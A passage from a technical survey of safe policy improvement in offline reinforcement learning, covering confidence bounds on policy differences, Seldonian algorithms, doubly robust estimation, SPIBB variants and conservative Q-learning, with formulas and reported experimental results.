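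The formula for the best constant comes from *Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) and gives β = 0.59 in this example. *Δ-OPE* also covers the common case in which the firm's everyday policy, the production policy, differs from the randomised logging policy that recorded the data. The factor w − 1 then becomes the difference between the new policy's and the production policy's probabilities, divided by the logging policy's probability. The estimated difference in performance is less noisy than the estimate of the new policy's own performance whenever the variance of the production policy's estimate is less than twice the covariance of the two policies' estimates. In one of the paper's simulations, the new policy was better by only 0.005. Separate confidence intervals for the two policies overlapped in every setting tested, so only intervals for the difference could detect the improvement.

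They also ran two experiments on a short-video platform with over 160 million monthly users. In each, they trained a policy to maximise a lower bound and compared it with the production policy for two weeks. With a bound on the return, the 95% interval for the gain in the platform's reward measure was 0.04% to 0.27%. With a bound on the difference, it was 0.14% to 0.32%, and the number of engaged users also rose slightly. Retention did not change detectably in either experiment. The intervals overlap, and the second experiment had 14.8 million users against 6.4 million in the first, so the comparison only weakly favours bounding the difference.

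Approximate tests of a difference can fail when the policies are nearly identical. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) requires the variance of the estimated difference to stay away from zero, which rules out policies that are too close. If a new policy treats only one visitor in a thousand differently, about one of 1,000 records contributes to the estimated difference, which is too few for a reliable normal approximation. The betting bounds of Waudby-Smith and colleagues, which they also apply to the "lift" of a new policy over the logging policy, do not depend on a normal approximation.

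These bounds hold only for a policy fixed in advance. Choosing the best of twenty advertisements afterwards can make the chosen bound wrong more often than its stated confidence level allows. Choosing q afterwards is harmless in the example, because the bounds for all values of q above 0.1 are multiples of one number, so they are right or wrong together.

### One candidate and one test

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues solve the selection problem by testing a single policy on records that the search has never used. The user chooses an error probability δ and a minimum performance level, written ρ₋. The algorithm has four steps:

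1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. For each policy in the search, use the training set to predict its expected return and the lower bound that the test set will give it.
3. If the predicted bound reaches ρ₋, score the policy by its predicted return. Otherwise, score it by the predicted bound. The policy with the highest score becomes the candidate.
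4. Compute the candidate's lower bound from the test set. If it reaches ρ₋, return the candidate. If not, return "no solution found".

The algorithm predicts a candidate policy's lower bound on the test set from the average and variance in the training set, but it uses the size of the test set to compute the margin. This prediction is useful because the policy with the highest predicted return would often fail the test. A policy with a lower predicted return may be a better choice if it can pass.

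Testing only one policy makes a union bound unnecessary. Thomas also tried the simplest alternative, picking the policy with the highest bound and checking that same bound against ρ₋, and found that its error rates were far too high. Setting aside a fifth of the records for the search widens a typical margin by about 12%, however many policies the search considers. With Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05, a union bound for as few as three policies widens the margin by more than that. But splitting the data leaves the search with only a fifth of it, so the search may pick a poor candidate.

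The guarantee is relative to ρ₋, which the experiments set to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. If that estimate is too low, a policy can pass the test and still be worse than the one it replaces. Testing the difference in performance between the two policies would avoid this problem.

### When a policy passes the test

A safe algorithm returns a bad policy with probability at most δ, but when it does return a policy, the probability that the policy is bad can be higher than δ. The dissertation illustrates this with an algorithm that returns "no solution found" 95% of the time and a random policy otherwise. If ρ₋ is higher than any policy can achieve, every policy this algorithm returns is bad, yet the algorithm still meets the definition of safe at δ = 0.05.

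Suppose a company runs the procedure on 100 separate problems, and the candidate is better than the baseline in only 10 of them. If the test passes half of the good candidates and 5% of the bad ones, about five good policies and four or five bad ones get through. Nearly half of the adopted policies are harmful, even though the error rate of each test was within its 5% limit. A pass is therefore more trustworthy when the search produces good candidates more often.

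Thomas later dropped the name "high-confidence policy improvement" because it wrongly suggested that the algorithm would improve the policy with high probability. Conservative policy iteration does guarantee this when the current policy is far enough from the best one. But on a small grid-navigation task, it needed more than 1,400 trajectories to change the policy once, by which point the other algorithms were close to the best policy. Thomas calls the comparison unfair, since Kakade and Langford derived their sample sizes to show how the method scales, not for practical use.

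### Mixing the candidate with the initial policy

With little training data, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on the training set and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues limit this by restricting the search to mixtures of the form

απ + (1 − α)π₀,

where π₀ is the initial policy and α lies between 0 and 1. If π₀ takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture's probability for that action must lie between 0.2 and 0.7. Cross-validation chooses α. The algorithm repeatedly searches on most of the training set, scores the result on the remainder, and keeps the value of α with the best average score.

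Mixing is especially useful in long tasks. A ratio of 3 at each of 20 steps gives an importance weight of 3.5 billion. If the new policy makes up a tenth of the mixture (α = 0.1), each ratio falls to 1.2 and the weight falls to 38. But in a task with one decision per record, mixing multiplies both the estimated difference and its margin by α, so it cannot turn a failing difference test into a passing one.

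### How much data the tests needed

On mountain car, the strict capped bound never changed the policy with 50 trajectories but improved it with 900. With cross-validation, 400 were enough. The bootstrap, whose guarantee is only approximate, improved the policy with as few as 50. With 5,000 trajectories, the strict bound, the t-test and the bootstrap all led to an optimal policy.

Cross-validation helped most when data were scarce or the bound was strict. On the grid task with 700 trajectories, the bootstrap did slightly worse with cross-validation than without it, probably because cross-validation confined the search to policies near the initial one when overfitting was no longer a problem.

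The third test used a simulator built from a large company's advertising data. The dissertation reports that the bootstrap could improve the policy in this test with about 1,000 trajectories. The results are averaged over only ten runs, so they are much less certain than the results for the other two tasks, which are averaged over 100.

Passing the test also does not establish how large the improvement is. Thomas used 100,000 trajectories to plot the lower bound for another advertising policy at every confidence level. The current policy's click rate was 0.432%. The new policy's 95% lower bound was 0.447%, an improvement of at least about 3% with 95% confidence. Its true click rate in the simulator was 0.496%, an improvement of about 15%. The plot lets a manager weigh a modest, near-certain gain against a larger, probable one. But each point is a separate guarantee, and the guarantees do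 not all hold at once with the stated confidence.

### Repeating the process

*Daedalus*, the incremental version, keeps a list of policies that have passed the test, starting with the initial policy. In each round it runs the listed policy with the highest predicted return and collects a new batch of trajectories. It adds one fifth of the batch to the training set and the rest to the test set, then searches for a candidate policy and tests it. If the candidate passes and looks better than every policy already on the list, *Daedalus* adds it, discards the test set and starts a new one.

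Each round has an error probability of at most δ, so the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds is at most kδ. The original paper gave a limit of 2δ for any number of rounds, which Thomas (2017) corrected in an erratum. At δ = 0.05, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. Whether the slightly smaller limit 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ holds is unknown, because the rounds share training data. A user who wants a fixed overall limit can allow an error probability of δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the next, and so on, though this widens the margins in later rounds.

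In the basic version of the test, the baseline is always the initial policy, so a policy adopted in round five must beat the initial policy but need not beat the one adopted in round four.

The experiments used a variant called *Daedalus2*, which never discards test data. This makes the test sets much larger, but the tests are no longer independent of the search. An early test result determines which policy runs next, and the training data from that policy help determine the next candidate, which is then tested on a set that includes the early records. Thomas and colleagues argue that the influence is small because it passes mainly through a yes-or-no result. Even so, the strict guarantee holds only until Daedalus2 first changes policy.

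Collecting data with improved policies made learning faster. With 200 trajectories on mountain car, the one-off algorithm reached an average normalised return of about 0.6 with the t-test or the bootstrap, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Learning was slower with the strict bound, but it also approached the best policy within several hundred trajectories.

Daedalus2 wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time on mountain car, against an allowed 5%, and never on the other two tasks. These results include the bootstrap and the t-test, so neither the normal approximation nor the reuse of test data pushed the error rate above the allowed level. The tasks may also partly explain the low rates, because a test can only make this error when the search produces a bad candidate.

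### Selecting and testing on the same records

A fixed split works badly when effects are small compared with the noise. The policy that looks best in one part of the data may look mediocre in the other and fail the test, even if many good policies exist. Requiring the policy to satisfy several conditions makes failure more likely.

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, address both problems. They distinguish a goal outcome, such as keeping users, from guardrail outcomes, such as the cost of sending text messages, which must not get much worse. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy must satisfy

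Vⱼ(new) ≥ (1 − ζⱼ) Vⱼ(baseline) for every guardrail j,

where ζⱼ is now the fraction of the baseline's value that the user is willing to lose. The goal can itself be a guardrail with ζⱼ = 0, which brings back the usual definition of safety. Like the tests above, the method bounds each difference from the baseline directly.

SNPL (safe noisy policy learning) limits how much any one record can influence the selection, instead of splitting the data. Its definition of stability comes from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics without revealing individual records. A randomised selection procedure is ε-stable if replacing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A stable selection depends little on chance features of the sample, so testing the selected policy on the same records is almost as good as testing it on new ones.

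The algorithm goes through a finite list of policies. For each one, it computes lower bounds on all the guardrail differences, takes the lowest, and adds random noise. If the result exceeds a noisy threshold, the policy joins a shortlist. The scan stops when the shortlist is full. The algorithm then recomputes the bounds for the shortlisted policies from all the records, without noise, and discards any policy with a bound at or below zero. It returns the remaining policy with the highest estimated goal outcome, or the baseline if none remains.

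The bounds must use a smaller error probability δ′ to allow for the selection. With ε = γ/√n, it is

δ′ = (δ − s) · exp(−γ²/2 − γ√(ln(2/s)/2)),

where s is a small part of the error probability that the user sets aside. Cho and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, for which the best s gives a δ′ of about 0.081. The correction is small and does not grow with the number of records. Their shortlist held at most ten policies, so with two guardrails the union bound had to cover only 20 bounds. Covering their full list of 2,949 policies would have required 5,898 bounds and made the main part of each margin nearly 40% wider.

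The test of the method used data from a randomised text-message experiment at a large technology company. The policies had to keep retention at least as high as the baseline's and could raise costs by up to half. The comparison methods were a union bound over all the policies and a version of high-confidence policy improvement that used a quarter, half or three quarters of the data for the search. Each result summarises 300 simulated data sets drawn from about 13,000 real records.

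With strict bounds and 12,000 records, SNPL returned a new policy 99% of the time, compared with at most 34% for the other methods, and its average gain in retention was about 150% higher than the next best. With approximate bounds and 1,000 records, it returned a new policy about 50% more often than the next best method. At 4,000 records, however, the union bound produced a larger average gain, because the noise was by then small enough for it to work and it could choose from every policy instead of a shortlist.

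SNPL never returned a policy that broke the constraints. When data splitting used approximate bounds with 500 records or fewer, up to 44% of the policies it returned broke them. The 10% limit applies to all runs, so the share among returned policies can exceed 10% even when the procedure respects the limit. Cho and colleagues attribute these violations to using approximate bounds on small samples.

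The experiment still involved one split, because the researchers had used most of the full data set of about 1.2 million records to construct the 2,949 candidate policies. SNPL removed the need to split the remaining 13,000 records again. The "true" values used to judge safety were also estimates.

SNPL did worse in a synthetic example with stronger effects. With 2,500 candidate policies, it found an improvement in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for the union bound and 51% for data splitting that used a quarter of the data for the search. This split had the largest average gain, about twice SNPL's. The results were similar with 500 and 1,000 policies. The added noise therefore helps mainly when there are many candidates and their effects are hard to detect.

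### Letting users state the constraint

The return is not always the quantity that must not get worse. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, generalised the safety test to other measures of harm, and *Science* published a later version of the work in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call their algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. If a(D) is the solution that an algorithm returns from data D, the algorithm must satisfy

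P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it. The user may impose several such constraints, each with its own δ. High-confidence policy improvement is the special case g(π) = ρ₋ − V(π).

The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. The user must then guess how large the penalty should be, and a poor guess can lead to unacceptable behaviour even when the reward looked reasonable. With a Seldonian algorithm, the user need only supply a way to recognise harm in a recorded outcome and an acceptable error probability. The algorithm's designer has the harder job of making the guarantee hold for whatever measure of harm the user supplies.

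The main reinforcement-learning example adjusts how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes injects before meals. The constraint is that dangerously low blood sugar must not become more common than under the initial treatment. This bounds a difference, but in a harm that the user measures separately from the reward. In a detailed simulator of human metabolism, a standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward included a penalty for it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data, at one record per day. With no errors in 200 trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which is well below the usual 5%.

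The same framework applies to predictions. The researchers used data from 43,303 students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability.

These guarantees cover only the harms that the user thought to define, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge. They limit the probability that a Seldonian algorithm returns a policy that breaks the constraint, whereas *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits the expected loss of the policy in use, averaged over possible data sets. An average limit can allow a serious violation on a few data sets if the others have little loss. The high-probability guarantee is stricter, but it makes the algorithm more conservative. *Conformal Policy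 Control* also points out that Seldonian algorithms certify their own solutions and cannot regulate a policy that somebody else has trained. The test in high-confidence policy improvement can accept or reject such a policy, but it cannot make a rejected one safe.

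## How can improvement be guaranteed in tasks with many steps?

The safety tests described so far give each trajectory one importance weight, the product of the probability ratios at all of its steps. Suppose that a new policy differs only modestly from the behaviour policy, so that the average squared ratio is 1.1 at every step, whatever happened earlier. (In the advertising example, raising B's share from 10% to about 19.5% would have this effect.) The averages multiply, so for a task with H steps

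d2 = 1.1^H,

which is about 6.7 for 20 steps and about 13,800 for 100. Ten thousand trajectories then have an effective sample size of about 1,490 in the shorter task and less than one in the longer task. An effective sample size of 1,000 with 100 steps would take 13.8 million trajectories.

### Weighting each reward separately

An action cannot influence rewards that came before it, so the weight of a reward need only cover the actions up to that point. If wₜ is the probability ratio at step t, rₜ the reward and γ the discount factor, the *per-decision* estimate from one trajectory is

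V̂ = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (w₁w₂…wₜ) rₜ.

This estimate is still right on average. In the 100-step task, the average squared weight of the tenth reward falls from 13,800 to 2.6. The weight of the last reward still contains all 100 ratios, so the method does not help when the only reward comes at the end.

Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the noise further by adding a predictive model. With a single decision, let R̂(x,a) be the model's prediction for action a, and R̂(x,π) the average prediction over the target policy's actions. The *doubly robust* estimate from one record is

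R̂(x,π) + w · (r − R̂(x,a)).

The model supplies a prediction, and the weighted term corrects it using the recorded reward. Suppose that a model fitted to earlier records predicts a click rate of 0.60 for advertisement B. For the policy that shows B to everybody, each visitor who saw A contributes 0.6. Each click on B contributes 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.6, and each visitor who ignored B contributes 0.6 − 10 × 0.6 = −5.4. The average is 0.60, as before, but the sample variance falls from 5.65 to 2.4. A poor model that predicted 0.90 would also give 0.60, with a variance of 3.2. (The match is exact here because B received exactly 10% of the traffic. In general the model's error cancels only on average.)

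The name comes from a version that also estimates the behaviour policy's probabilities. With enough data, that version is right if either the model or the probabilities are right.

For longer tasks, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at every step. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. If Q̂ is the model's estimate of it, then

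Dₜ = Q̂(sₜ,π) + wₜ · (rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ)).

The calculation works backwards from the last step, and D₁ is the estimate for the trajectory. The model must come from records other than those used for the correction, so the usual procedure is to fit it on one half of the data, apply the correction to the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results.

A good model removes the noise that comes from the behaviour policy's random choices, but not the noise from random rewards or random changes of state. Jiang and Li proved that some of this remaining noise is unavoidable. If nothing is known about the environment, so that every different history counts as a different state, no unbiased estimator can have a smaller variance per trajectory than

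Σₜ E[(w₁…wₜ₋₁)² · Var(V(sₜ) | earlier steps)],

where V(sₜ) is the target policy's expected return from step t onwards. The doubly robust estimate reaches this limit when its model is perfect. The squared products are still in the formula, so if chance events late in a long task matter, the exponential growth belongs to the problem and a cleverer unbiased estimator cannot remove it.

They also tested the estimator in safe policy improvement, on a 100-step version of mountain car with a behaviour policy that chose among three actions at random. They fitted models to between 20% and 80% of the trajectories and found the best policy for each model. They then mixed each of these policies with the behaviour policy in ten proportions, which gave 40 candidates. They picked the candidate with the highest estimate minus C standard errors, or kept the behaviour policy if no candidate had a better bound.

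The doubly robust version improved performance far more than per-decision weights, which could not be used to approve any policy very different from the random one. Both methods did best with C = 0, which means no caution, because nearly all the candidates were good. Jiang and Li therefore repeated the experiment with a search for the worst policies. In that experiment, smaller values of C made both methods less safe. For the same C and 5,000 trajectories, the doubly robust version was at least as safe as per-decision weights. The bounds relied on a normal approximation and on the same records used to choose among the candidates, so the experiment compares the safety of the two methods but does not establish a guarantee for either.

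### Learning how the environment works

Stronger assumptions can avoid the products altogether. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the process got there. The model consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), rewards R(s,a) and a discount factor γ. Two trajectories that reach the same state by different routes now provide evidence about the same probabilities, so a simple count can estimate them:

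P̂(s′|s,a) = (number of times a in s led to s′) / N(s,a),

where N(s,a) is the number of records of that state–action pair. The return of any policy then follows from solving the equations

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′).

There are no importance weights, and the best policy may join the first half of one recorded trajectory to the second half of another.

The optimiser's curse now acts through pairs with few records, because the fitted model can treat a single lucky result as certain. The standard analysis limits the total absolute error in the estimated probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

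e(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) )

for all pairs at once, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The factor 2^|S| comes from a union bound over every possible set of next states.

### Robust baseline regret

A cautious planner can consider every model within these limits and choose the policy with the best worst-case return. This tends to reject good policies. Suppose a delivery firm earns between 0 and 10 a day under its current rules, depending on traffic that the records describe poorly. A new rule for the last stop adds between 1 and 2 in any traffic. The new policy is better in every plausible model, but its worst case is 1, far below the old policy's best case of 10.

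Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, therefore compare the two policies within the same model. They look for

max over π of min over M of [V_M(π) − V_M(baseline)],

where M ranges over the plausible models. In the delivery example the new policy scores 1. The baseline itself always scores zero, so the best score cannot be negative, and the resulting policy is at least as good as the baseline whenever the true model is among the plausible ones. The policy improves on the baseline where the model is accurate and falls back to it elsewhere. This is the counterpart, for models, of bounding the difference between two importance-weighted estimates.

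But the calculation is hard. Ordinary worst-case planning involves only one policy's return, so the worst transition probabilities can be found state by state. Here the same probabilities determine the returns of both the new policy and the baseline. Making a state worse also hurts the baseline if the baseline goes there. The effect on the difference between the two returns depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which depends on the probabilities everywhere else, so the problem can't be split into one small problem per state. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. They also showed that sometimes only randomised policies solve it.

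They proposed approximations instead. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, describe the current form of one called RaMDP, for "reward-adjusted MDP", which replaces each estimated reward with

R̂(s,a) − κ/√N(s,a)

and then finds the best policy in the usual way. With κ = 2, a pair with four records loses 1 from its reward at every visit, and a pair with 400 loses 0.1.

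### SPIBB: keep the old policy where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, took a simpler approach, known as SPIBB, which restricts the policies that the search may consider. The user chooses a threshold N, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Count the records of each state–action pair, and call a pair uncertain if it has N records or fewer.
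2. Fit the transition probabilities and rewards to the data.
3. Compute the action values of the current policy in the fitted model, starting with the behaviour policy.
4. In each state, leave the behaviour policy's probability on every uncertain action, and move all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

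Suppose that the records contain 200 visits to some state where three actions are possible, and that N = 10.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 140 | 56 | 4 |
| Estimated action value | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Behaviour policy | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Best policy in the fitted model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SPIBB | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Ordinary planning always chooses action 3, based on only four records. SPIBB takes action 3 exactly as often as the behaviour policy does and moves the probability of action 1 to action 2. Such a large shift, repeated over many steps, would produce enormous trajectory weights. SPIBB allows it because the method doesn't penalise distance from the behaviour policy itself. It only checks whether each state-action pair has enough records.

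A relaxed version lets the policy reduce the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it. If action 3 had an estimated value of 0.5, the relaxed version would set its probability to zero, while the strict version would keep it at 0.02. Only the strict version has a proof of safety, though the relaxed one did better in the original tests.

The strict guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return falls short of the behaviour policy's by at most

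ζ = [4V_max/(1 − γ)] · √( (2/N) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − [V̂(new) − V̂(behaviour)],

where V_max is the largest absolute expected return and V̂ now means the return in the fitted model. Raising N reduces the possible loss from estimation error, but it also leaves fewer pairs where the policy can change.

*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends SPIBB to cases where the behaviour policy is unknown. It also summarises benchmark tests in which SPIBB and a later variant were significantly more reliable than the other algorithms and tied with RaMDP for the best average performance. On a task with continuous states, they beat RaMDP on both reliability and average performance. Laroche and colleagues built a neural-network version, SPIBB-DQN, and showed its benefits on a navigation task.

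Scholl and colleagues later ran 10,000 trials on each of two benchmarks and measured both average performance and performance in the worst 1% of trials. Methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, such as RaMDP, generally had the best averages. Methods that restrict the policy, such as SPIBB, generally did better in the worst trials, especially with little data. SPIBB was the weakest of the restricting methods, and ordinary planning did very badly in its worst trials. The researchers tuned every algorithm's settings on the benchmarks, which someone with only previously collected data could not do.

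### A gap in a safety proof

A sharp threshold treats a pair with 10 records quite differently from one with 11. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaced it with a budget. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

Σₐ e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where π_b is the behaviour policy and e(s,a) is an error limit that shrinks like 1/√N(s,a). In the example above, moving probability from action 1 to action 3 would use up the budget about 2.7 times as fast as moving it to action 2.

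The safety proof for soft SPIBB assumed that uncertainty does not grow too quickly along a trajectory. On average, the error limit at the next step had to be less than 1/γ times the limit at the current one, where γ is the discount factor. Scholl and colleagues found a counterexample in which a state has one action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the data contain 1,000 visits to the first state and n is 2, each final state has about 500 visits, so its error limit is √2 times as large. In general the ratio is at least √n, so two final states break the assumption when the discount factor is above 0.71. On randomly generated test problems, they found no discount factor above 0.6 at which the assumption held for every state-action pair.

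The counterexample invalidates the proof but doesn't show that soft SPIBB is dangerous, and the algorithm performed well in the same paper's tests. Scholl and colleagues repaired the guarantee by requiring that, in every state, the new policy's actions be at least as good on average as the behaviour policy's, judged by the returns that followed those actions in the records. The loss is then at most εG_max/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where G_max is the largest absolute return and the recorded returns are assumed to be independent. The repaired version did slightly worse than the original. Another variant, which has no proof, performed best in the SPIBB family. It counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget.

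### How much data a useful guarantee needs

The second benchmark, Wet Chicken, has a boat on a river with 25 positions and five actions. The reward rises as the boat nears a waterfall, and going over the edge sends it back to the start. SPIBB performed best there with N = 7, for which the formula allows a loss of about 4,350 at δ = 0.05, before subtracting the improvement in the fitted model. Returns lie between 0 and 80, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any possible loss.

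Scholl and colleagues calculate that limiting the loss to 8 would require 1.83 million records of each pair before the policy could change there (the formula above gives 2.07 million). They left SPIBB out of their test of meaningful guarantees because it would return the behaviour policy unless it had far more than 10 million steps of data. The next table shows how the remaining methods did when the behaviour policy earned 29.5 and the best possible policy earned 43.1. The table's figures are averages over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

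| Recorded steps | Repaired soft SPIBB, Hoeffding | Repaired soft SPIBB, empirical Bernstein | DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 |

The repaired algorithm guaranteed a return of only 21.5 at every sample size. DUIPI, which estimates the variance of each action value and subtracts a multiple of its standard deviation, guaranteed 37.6 with a million steps. But its guarantee assumes the errors in the action values are normally distributed and ignores the correlations between them. All the bounds held in every run, which suggests they were looser than necessary.

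Much of the looseness comes from the factor 2^|S|, which allows for an action that could lead to any state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this factor by splitting each transition into a series of yes-or-no questions. If an action can lead to four states, the first question is whether it led to state 1. If it did not, the next is whether it led to state 2, and so on. Each question has only two answers, so their probabilities are easier to estimate, and multiplying the probabilities along the series gives back the original transition probabilities. The split is used only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same. In the formula for ζ, the logarithm becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ).

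They tightened the bound again by replacing the general error limit with one based on the beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about the probability of a yes-or-no outcome when all values of that probability are equally plausible beforehand. The table shows how many records each formula requires per pair, with four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and an allowed loss of 0.1.

| States | Original SPIBB | Yes-or-no questions | Beta distribution |
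|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 million | 15 million | 10 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 16 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million | 22 million |

The requirement used to grow in proportion to the number of states and now grows only with the logarithm of that number, but Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that it is still too large to meet in practice. For their experiments, they therefore chose an ordinary small threshold for SPIBB, computed the (very large) loss it allows, and found the lower threshold that allows the same loss under the new bounds. On a grid-navigation task, SPIBB with the beta threshold began to improve the policy with about half as much data.

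Knowledge of the environment can save much more data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* made SPIBB less conservative by using the separate variables that make up a state. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, consider state-action pairs that are known to share the same probabilities, even if the values of those probabilities are unknown. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. Records from all the squares can then be pooled into one estimate, so 50 squares with four records each provide 200 records for it.

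Their other technique needs no data. It computes the return an action could bring if every chance event went well, and the return the user could secure from the same state if every chance event went badly. If the first return is lower than the second, no optimal policy uses that action, so the algorithm can delete it.

On two of the five test problems, pooling records reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100. Deleting actions had no effect on three of the problems but reduced the data needed by up to a factor of 100 on the other two. A more exact method of finding useless actions took six hours to show that a single pair could not be deleted.

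Pooling also made some bad runs worse, because one wrong estimate affects many pairs. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, some runs ended with a policy worse than the old one. Raising the threshold from 200 records to 1,000 reduced this problem while keeping most of the savings. Engelen and colleagues note that every loss stayed within the guaranteed limit, but at the lower threshold that limit was 41 points. If each round is worth one point either way, no policy could score more than 40 points below another.

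### Conservative Q-learning

Counting records works only if the same states keep recurring. A robot's joint angles and camera images almost never repeat exactly, so algorithms for these tasks train a neural network to estimate Q(s,a) for any state and action. Standard training adjusts the network until Q(s,a) matches a target, r + γQ(s′,a′), where s′ is the next recorded state and a′ is the action the new policy would take there. If a′ is missing from the data, its value is a guess. The policy moves towards actions whose guessed values are high, and the errors then spread to the values of earlier states.

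Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the training objective:

α · (average Q over the new policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions).

Minimising it lowers the values of actions that the new policy favours and raises the values of actions in the data. With a separate entry for each pair instead of a network, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

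Q(s,a) = target − α · [π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1].

If the new policy takes an action ten times as often as the behaviour policy, each update subtracts 9α from that action's value. If the data contain no records of an action, the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies is infinite, and nothing in the objective stops its value from falling.

Some individual values end up too high, because the same formula raises the values of actions that the new policy takes less often. But the bracket's average over the new policy's actions is d2(s) − 1, where d2(s) is the second-moment divergence between the two policies in state s. This is never negative, so the new policy's estimated value goes down. The reductions add up over the steps instead of multiplying. With a d2 of 1.1 at each of 100 steps and no discounting, the total reduction is 10α, whereas the trajectory weights have a d2 of 13,800.

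The result is a valid lower bound if α is large enough for the reduction to exceed the sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√N(s) as visits to the state accumulate. The required α is proportional to 1/(d2(s) − 1), so it becomes very large in states where the new policy has hardly changed. In the advertising example, α = 0.01 turns the objective into

0.5 + 0.1q − 0.01(q − 0.1)²/0.09,

which is highest when B's share is 55%. With α fixed and the same click rates, the answer would be 55% for any number of records, so α must fall as data accumulate if the penalty is to reflect the evidence.

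Kumar and colleagues also proved a form of safe policy improvement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy loses at most

ζ = C · average of √(|A| d2(s)/N(s)) − [V̂(new) − V̂(behaviour)],

where the average is over the states that the new policy visits in the fitted model, and C grows roughly like 1/(1 − γ)². The square root has the same form as the Cantelli margin, except that d2 refers to a single decision and N(s) counts visits to a single state. A larger gain in the fitted model reduces ζ and can make it negative, which would certify an improvement. The bound is loose near the behaviour policy, since its first term stays positive even when nothing has changed.

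The practical algorithm adds about 20 lines of code to standard programs. It raises and lowers the network's outputs by gradient steps, using a smooth maximum of the outputs over all actions instead of their average under the new policy. α is either adjusted automatically during training or set by hand, without checking that it is large enough for the theorem, and ζ is not computed. The proofs cover tables, linear functions and some idealised neural networks. Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

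Experiments on three data sets from a simulated hopping robot tested the lower bound. The algorithm predicted returns that were 7 to 43 points below the true ones. A version that lowers the value of every action predicted returns that were 23 to 157 points too low. Taking the lowest prediction from several networks, a common safeguard, overestimated returns by between about 2,500 and many billions of points.

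Conservative Q-learning improved performance most when the data came from a mixture of policies. On records that combined random and expert hopping, it had a normalised score of 110.5, compared with 11.1 for the best alternative. On purely expert records it scored 109.9, compared with 109.0 for imitating the data. It was also the only method that ever reached the goal in the largest maze, though it scored only about 15 out of 100 there. Each score is an average of four runs.

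Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the method is often too pessimistic in practice. They lower the values of unfamiliar states instead of unfamiliar actions, and report better results than conservative Q-learning on standard robot tasks. Their version has its own bound on ζ, again proved for the case without neural networks. Its practical algorithm also adjusts the size of the penalty during training.

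## Is maximising a lower bound better than maximising the estimate?

The complaint that conservative Q-learning is too pessimistic also applies to any other rule that ranks policies by their lower bounds. Such a rule can pass over the best policy just because there are few records of it. Ranking policies by their estimates can lead to choosing a bad policy for the same reason. A short proof shows how much performance can be lost under each rule.

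### One inequality for three rules

Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's estimate V̂(π) is within a margin m(π) of its true expected return V(π). A search picks the policy with the highest value of

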